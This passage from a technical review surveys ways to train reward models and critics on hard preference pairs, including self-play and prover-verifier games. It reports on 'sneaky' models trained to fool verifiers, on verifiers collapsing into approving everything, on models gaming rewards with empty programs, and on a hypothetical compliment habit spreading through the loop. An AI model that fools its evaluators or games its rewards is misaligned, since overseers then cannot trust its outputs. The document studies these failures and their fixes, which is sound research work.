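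The loss probably matters as well, since likelihood displacement affects policies and not reward models. DPO's implicit reward is also a weaker evaluator than an explicit reward model, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) rules out one natural explanation, that a policy has to learn to write good responses before it can recognise them. Whatever the cause, the share of hard pairs that a policy can tolerate under DPO (such as 64% or 81% of a dataset) is a poor guide to the share that an evaluator can use.

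One simulation of training reward models on ambiguous pairs leaves open whether discarding those pairs would help. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained small networks on artificial comparisons and made a growing share of them nearly random, with a 40–60% chance of either response winning. As that share grew, choices based on the learned reward got worse. But the ambiguous comparisons replaced clear ones, so the networks also had fewer clear comparisons to learn from. Testing whether discarding helps would require comparing networks trained with the ambiguous pairs to networks trained after removing them without replacing them.

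### Where can labels for hard pairs come from?

If hard pairs are worth using only with reliable labels, someone has to label them reliably when ordinary annotators can't tell the responses apart. In the SAGE study, people disagreed with each other far more often when the same model had written all the answers.

 

#### Checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can decide which response is right. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a trustworthy checker: its verdicts are accurate, checking a response takes much less work than writing one, and a model trained against the checker cannot learn to fool it. According to the paper, such checkers exist only in formal domains like computer-checked proofs, program execution and games.

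Even there, checking only the conclusion can miss an error. The valid and the flawed proof in the first section both reach the true conclusion that n is even, so a judge would have to check each step to tell them apart. Checkable answers can provide many hard pairs in mathematics and programming, but they are little help in deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder.

#### Deliberate degradation

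A developer can also make a good response slightly worse, which creates a pair that is hard to judge but has a known label. RM-Bench's chat pairs are made this way. *Causal Rubrics* also includes pairs labelled as ties, which teach the reward model to ignore differences that should not matter.

The label is right only if the edit makes the response worse. According to GPT-4o, a fair number of the middle pairs in *Curriculum-RLAIF* did not meet this condition when a weak model wrote them. An evaluator may also learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the fault. J-Zero takes a related approach and derives its labels from the roles models play in training.

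#### Expert panels

Several experts can outvote one expert's mistake, but only if each is clearly better than chance. If every expert is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, a majority of five is right 59% of the time, and it would take about 70 experts to reach 80%. When people disagree because their tastes differ, a vote shows which response is more popular, and a larger panel does not make that answer more correct.

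Better tools may help more than extra votes, because they raise each expert's accuracy. Liu, Zeng and colleagues required their annotators to check facts with a search engine and to test code by having a language model run it. The annotators could consult other AI models but remained responsible for the final judgment.

### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

An evaluator might not need labels for hard problems if what it learns from easy ones carries over. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They trained evaluators on levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. The evaluators scored single solutions, some of them step by step, and did not learn from preference pairs.

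In one test, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the evaluator's scores weighted each solution's vote on the answer. This beat a simple majority vote, with a larger advantage on hard problems. An evaluator also helped with programming. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with a single program, and 10.7% when an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among 16 of its programs.

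The gains were less impressive when the evaluator was used to train a policy by reinforcement learning. In the best run, overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% achieved earlier with a model trained on all levels. Accuracy on the easy problems rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on the hard ones it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems.

Later studies of solvers give mixed results on how well training on easy data transfers to hard tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data achieved 70–100% of the improvement from training on hard data. Easy data could work better when the hard data was noisier or more expensive to collect, but the benefit began to shrink when the difficulty gap was large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer,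 whether from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a solver trained on the hardest of five difficulty levels scored 94.5% on the easiest, while one trained on the easiest scored 52.0% on the hardest. Part of this gap must come from the test problems, since the hardest level would be difficult after any training.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared how well language models solve problems with how well they check other models' solutions. Better solvers were also better checkers on problems of medium difficulty, but not on the hardest problems, where even the best solvers succeeded at most 60% of the time. An evaluator trained on easy problems may therefore be able to label somewhat harder pairs, but the hardest pairs would still need labels from another source.

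## Can training opponents supply pairs of the right difficulty?

Most of the curricula above choose from an existing pool of pairs. A developer can instead train a second model to produce the examples and reward it when the evaluator gets them wrong. As the evaluator improves, the second model has to produce harder examples to earn the same reward, so difficulty rises without a schedule or a threshold. The way an example is made can also determine its label, which would help with the hardest pairs, where ordinary labels are least reliable.

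In experiments so far, a critic improved over two rounds of such training, and a policy improved over ten rounds with a reward model that kept learning alongside it. No experiment has shown that matched difficulty caused these improvements.

The approach grew out of prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied them to large language models. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores the solutions. The prover earns reward for high-scoring solutions that are correct when it plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the sneaky role. The verifier is a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Each round, Kirchner and colleagues retrained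 it from the same starting point on a mix of solutions from all the provers so far. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find incorrect solutions that scored as highly as correct ones.

### Altering correct steps to train a critic

Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted solutions that people could check easily. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, used a similar game to train the evaluator itself. SPC stands for Self-Play Critic. The critic reads a mathematics problem and part of a solution, then decides whether the latest step is correct. Its opponent, the sneaky generator, rewrites correct steps as incorrect ones. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and both first learn their roles from PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps that people marked as correct or incorrect. A round of the game has five steps:

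1. Three language models solve problems, and the method picks a random step from a solution that reached the right answer.
2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five error types, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The model that wrote the solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.
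4. The critic assesses the altered step. If it detects the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the generator gets +1 and the critic −1.
5. Both models train on the results by reinforcement learning. The critic's data also include unaltered steps, so it cannot succeed by calling every step wrong.

The check in the third step replaces a human label but requires many extra solution attempts. It excludes any mistake that the solver sometimes notices and fixes, so the critic trains only on errors from which the solver never recovers. It could also mislabel a valid step as an error if the step misleads the solver.

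Training the sneaky generator also requires the check, because altered steps that fail it serve as negative examples. When Chen and colleagues left those examples out, only 12.1% of the generator's steps ruined the solution, compared with 21.5% before any self-play.

The critics were tested on 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from ProcessBench, which contains human-annotated steps from solutions by 12 language models. In the table, the number after each name is the number of self-play rounds. Both second-round runs also used the data from the first round.

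| Critic | Game that supplied new data | Opponent's win rate | Accuracy on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | None | Does not apply | 70.8% |
| Critic-1 | Sneaky-0 against Critic-0 | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| Second round, first attempt | Sneaky-1 against Critic-1 | 13.2% | 72.0% |
| Critic-2 | Sneaky-1 against Critic-0 | 32.5% | 77.7% |

#### Did the closer match make the difference?

Chen and colleagues attribute the failed attempt to the lopsided game, drawing an analogy to chess players, who learn most from opponents of similar strength. One plausible explanation is that the critic, which assesses each altered step four times, probably learns most when its assessments of a step disagree, like the judges described earlier. Critic-1 scored 76.8% using such contrasts and 75.0% without them. If the critic had an 86.8% chance of being right on every altered step, only 43% of the steps would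 yield a contrast, whereas a 67.5% chance would raise that share to 78%.

However, the two attempts differed in more than the balance of the game. Critic-2 started again from Critic-0 and trained on both rounds of data together. The failed attempt seems to have continued from Critic-1, which had already trained on the first round's data and would have seen it twice. Chen and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause. In addition, all the assessments in Critic-2's data came from Critic-0, the model it started from, whereas the failed run mixed assessments by two critics.

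The win rates are not conclusive either. The largest gain came in the first round, against an opponent that won only 20.6% of the time. If balance alone explained the results, opponents would have to switch from harmful to helpful at a win rate somewhere between 13% and 21%.

By the previous section's calculation, label errors could also make a lopsided game harmful. If 3% of the altered steps that pass the check are actually valid, and the critic correctly accepts them, these mislabeled steps would make up 9% of its losses against an opponent that wins 32.5% of the time, but 23% against one that wins 13.2% of the time.

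A useful control would be to train Critic-0 on both the first round's data and the data from the lopsided game. If accuracy were still near 72%, the new data would be the cause, rather than the starting model.

The benefit of the closer match is also small. Critic-2 beat Critic-1 by 0.9 points on ProcessBench, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Critic-2 also had more self-play data (13,200 examples compared with 6,400). On test steps from PRM800K the gain was larger, from 72.8% to 75.8%. But Critic-2's data came entirely from games against the initial critic. Training on games between the improved critic and the improved generator made the critic worse, so the experiment does not show that such a game can keep producing useful examples.

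### Labels that follow from how responses were made

For open-ended requests such as letters or travel plans, no final answer can confirm that a change has ruined a response. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, get their labels from the way each response was produced. Their system trains three models in turn:

- The challenger writes tasks and earns more reward when the solver's answers get low scores. A penalty discourages it from repeating itself.
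- The solver learns to write answers that get high scores. It trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, a version of the variance-based selection described earlier.
- The third model, which the paper calls the judge, gives each answer a single score, so it is a reward model in the terms used here. It starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was already strong on RM-Bench.

Chu and colleagues construct two kinds of pair whose labels do not depend on the reward model's scores, because training on labels determined by those scores would mostly reinforce the model's existing biases.

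In a role pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same task. The solver's answer is labeled better because the solver has trained to answer tasks, while the challenger has trained only to write them.

To make an amplification pair, the challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labeled better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task. These pairs are meant to expose the reward model to answers slightly better than the solver can currently produce in one attempt.

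#### How often the labels were right

Chu and colleagues had an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the responses in every pair in both orders, and they excluded ties. For role pairs, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels in the first iteration, but the match rate later fell to about 66%. For amplification pairs, the rate started at 21.1%, stayed below 50% for the first three iterations, and later reached 70–80%.

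The decline for role pairs is partly what an adaptive curriculum should produce. As the tasks get harder, the solver's advantage over the challenger becomes less clear, so the comparisons get closer without a difficulty schedule. But label noise also rises, from about 12% to about a third.

The early amplification labels are a bigger problem. Each iteration used equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so in the first iteration only about 54% of all the labels agreed with Claude. The errors are also concentrated in one recognisable kind of pair, so training would teach the reward model to prefer the worse answer on those pairs.

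Chu and colleagues explain that splitting a task helps only once the solver can reliably handle the subtasks. The models also started without instruction training, so the challenger may have been bad at combining the answers.

The wrong labels did little visible damage, probably because there were so few. Each iteration trained the reward model on 512 pairs, so the first three iterations used fewer than 800 amplification pairs. During those iterations, the solver did about as well as one trained with a frozen reward model.

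The results of training the reward model on only one kind of pair are harder to explain. The table gives the solver's average scores on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| Reward model's training pairs | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| Amplification pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| None (frozen) | 52.72 | 16.37 |

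Amplification pairs alone worked better than role pairs alone, even though most of the amplification pairs' labels were wrong at first. The more accurate labels from later iterations may have outweighed the early ones. Some of the gain might also come from changing the reward model at all, since a solver has more time to exploit the flaws of a frozen one. Updating the reward model on pairs with random labels would test this.

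It might also help if the developer held back the amplification pairs until people or an outside judge had checked the labels on a small sample and found most of them right. Chu and colleagues used both kinds of pairs from the start.

#### Ten iterations of improvement

A 4-billion-parameter solver improved through all ten iterations, finishing 9.47 points above its starting model on the checkable tasks and 11.23 points above it on the open-ended ones. Two earlier self-training methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked at the second iteration. With a frozen reward model, the solver scored about as well for three iterations as it did without freezing, but then levelled off and finished 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones.

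Chu and colleagues conclude that a frozen reward model limits how far the solver can improve, because the solver's answers eventually differ in ways the reward model cannot distinguish. If so, a weaker reward model should limit the solver more, but on the open-ended tasks the solver scored 19.58 with a smaller frozen reward model of 3 billion parameters and 16.37 with the larger frozen one. Updating the smaller reward model raised the scores on the two kinds of task by 0.56 and 2.75 points. The paper does not report variation between training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, although updating helped on both kinds of task and at both sizes.

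The reward model's average accuracy on RM-Bench also rose, from 92.61% to 93.95%. On the hard comparisons, where the incorrect response has the richer style, accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. It was unchanged on the normal comparisons and fell slightly on the easy ones, from 97.40% to 96.66%. This is a much better trade-off than that of the reweighting by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, which lost about as much on the easy comparisons as it gained on the hard ones. Among the domains, chat improved most, by 3.70 points, which fits the kind of task the challenger writes.

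These figures are direct evidence about an evaluator, but they lack a comparison with a reward model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The gain could come from additional training in general rather than from pairs that got harder as the solver improved.

### Evaluators that learn alongside a generator

An evaluator can also keep up with a generator that is not its opponent. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Test cases determine which programs are correct, so the labels are reliable. In one version, the model learned to compare programs it had just written, while in another it compared a fixed set it had written before training.

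At test time, each model wrote 16 programs per problem and chose one through a tournament of comparisons. The version trained on its current programs chose a correct program more often on all three programming benchmarks. This agrees with the earlier finding that judges do better on strong responses when trained on such responses. But the test measures writing and comparing together, so the advantage might partly come from writing better programs.

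*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics problems without known answers. The model acts as both a solver, which attempts each problem many times, and a verifier, which checks whether a proposed answer fits the problem. When at least 60% of the attempts agree, the most common answer serves as the label for training the verifier. When fewer than 40% agree, the verifier selects an answer for the solver to train on. The verifier therefore gets its clearest training signal from problems the solver has nearly mastered, and then helps the solver learn harder ones.

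When the verifier was frozen, its error rate rose above 35% as the solver changed. The solver's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, was 9.8%, compared with 18.2% when the verifier kept learning. Its accuracy was also lower on the other four benchmarks. The updated verifier made far fewer formatting errors, so part of its advantage may not come from better checking.

#### Critics fitted to the model they advise

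For a critic that gives advice, the right difficulty also depends on what the recipient can do with the advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics for creative writing and research reports. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the actor, the model that wrote the draft, revises it once for each critique. A separate 120-billion-parameter judge then scores each critique from 1 to 10, based on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The critic learns from these scores, and the actor then trains with DPO to prefer its improved drafts to the originals.

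To test whether the fit between critic and actor matters, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different actor, and then used each critic to help train the same Qwen3-8B actor. That actor scored 72.33 on WritingBench before training. It reached 74.62 with the critic trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 75.08 with the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 75.96 with the one trained with Qwen3-8B itself. This is fairly clean evidence that matching the critic to the actor helps, because the critics had the same starting point and training budget.

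When the critic and actor took turns training for three rounds, the score rose further, to 76.72. On 50 prompts, human raters compared the resulting actor with one trained in a single stage, and preferred the first on 36 and the second on 5. But the alternating version also updated DPO's reference model in each round, and Pattnaik and colleagues found that such updates can matter more than the order of the pairs. Training the actor for three rounds with an unchanged critic would show how much the critic's adaptation contributed. The scores also measure the actor's writing, not how well the critic finds errors.

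### How training together can fail

#### Opponents of the wrong strength

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the two were the same size, the verifier's robustness stopped improving from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers note that poorly chosen training settings could also explain these failures.

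Training can work with models of equal size in at least some versions of the game, since Chen and colleagues' critic and generator both had 7 billion parameters. Win rate is probably a better guide than size because it measures the models' current relative strength. A developer who saves earlier versions of both models can pair the ones closest in strength, as Chen and colleagues did for their successful second round.

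#### Artificial errors

An opponent's errors may differ from the mistakes models make by accident. Chen and colleagues' generator can choose from only five types of error. Kirchner and colleagues found that, in one variant of their game, the sneaky prover did not take steadily longer to fool the verifier. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles had developed different writing styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

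ProcessBench consists of mistakes that models made by accident, so the critic's gain there shows that training on artificial errors can carry over to natural ones. The results are less reassuring on DeltaBench, which has much longer solutions by reasoning models. Average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% over the two rounds, but only because the critic accepted more of the correct steps, up from 45.9% to 68.2%. The share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

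On PRM800K, the first round had the opposite effect. The critic caught 86.1% of errors, up from 74.2%, but accepted only 59.4% of correct steps, down from 67.8%. A developer should therefore track both rates, not only the average.

#### Shared blind spots

If a model's own answers supply the labels for its evaluator, both can make the same mistakes with no disagreement to reveal them. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. A model that trains on its own most common answers becomes more consistent, even on problems where its most common answer is wrong. In their example, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% during training.

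The remedy is to have the same model also verify its solutions, and to drop a problem from training unless most verdicts accept the most common answer. With this filter, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% over training. On a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at verifying its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

Much of this increase comes from better solutions. The model was right on 50.1% of its first attempts before training and 76.8% afterwards, so a verifier that accepted everything would have improved by almost as much. The verifier's lead over accepting everything grew from about 4 points to about 10. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the trained verifier was accurate 58.8% of the time. Only 14.6% of those solutions were right, so rejecting them all would have been about 85% accurate. The verifier learned from majority answers,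 which may be why it still accepts so many wrong solutions to hard problems.

#### Drift of the standard

A model rewarded by its own verdicts can increase its reward by becoming lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model that checked its own responses against a list of requirements. The measured reward rose, but accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the model, acting as verifier, ends up approving nearly every requirement. To prevent it, they also train the verifier on examples with known labels, replay earlier examples and penalise a general rise in approvals.

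Singh, Li and colleagues describe two other failures that can occur even when test cases supply the labels. Their verifier scores each program, and its reward depends on how close that score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is to the truth. If the reward is 1 minus the distance, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A random guess of 0 or 1 earns the same on average, so the reward does not push a verifier that cannot tell the programs apart towards a definite score. They therefore give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth.

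The other failure occurs when both programs in a pair are wrong. The model can then earn reward as a verifier by writing empty programs that are easy to reject. To remove this incentive, Singh, Li and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

The Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward model some protection against leniency because it depends only on the margin between two scores, but the model's preferences can still drift. Suppose the solver in Chu and colleagues' system starts to open every answer with a compliment and the challenger does not. The role pairs would then train the reward model to prefer compliments, the solver would get higher rewards for them, and nothing in the loop would correct the habit. The RM-Bench results suggest that this did not happen with length or formatting, but the benchmark does not test for other habits. To catch those, a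 developer would need people outside the loop to label pairs, and would have to keep adding recent responses, because pairs collected before the first iteration will not include a habit that appears in the eighth.
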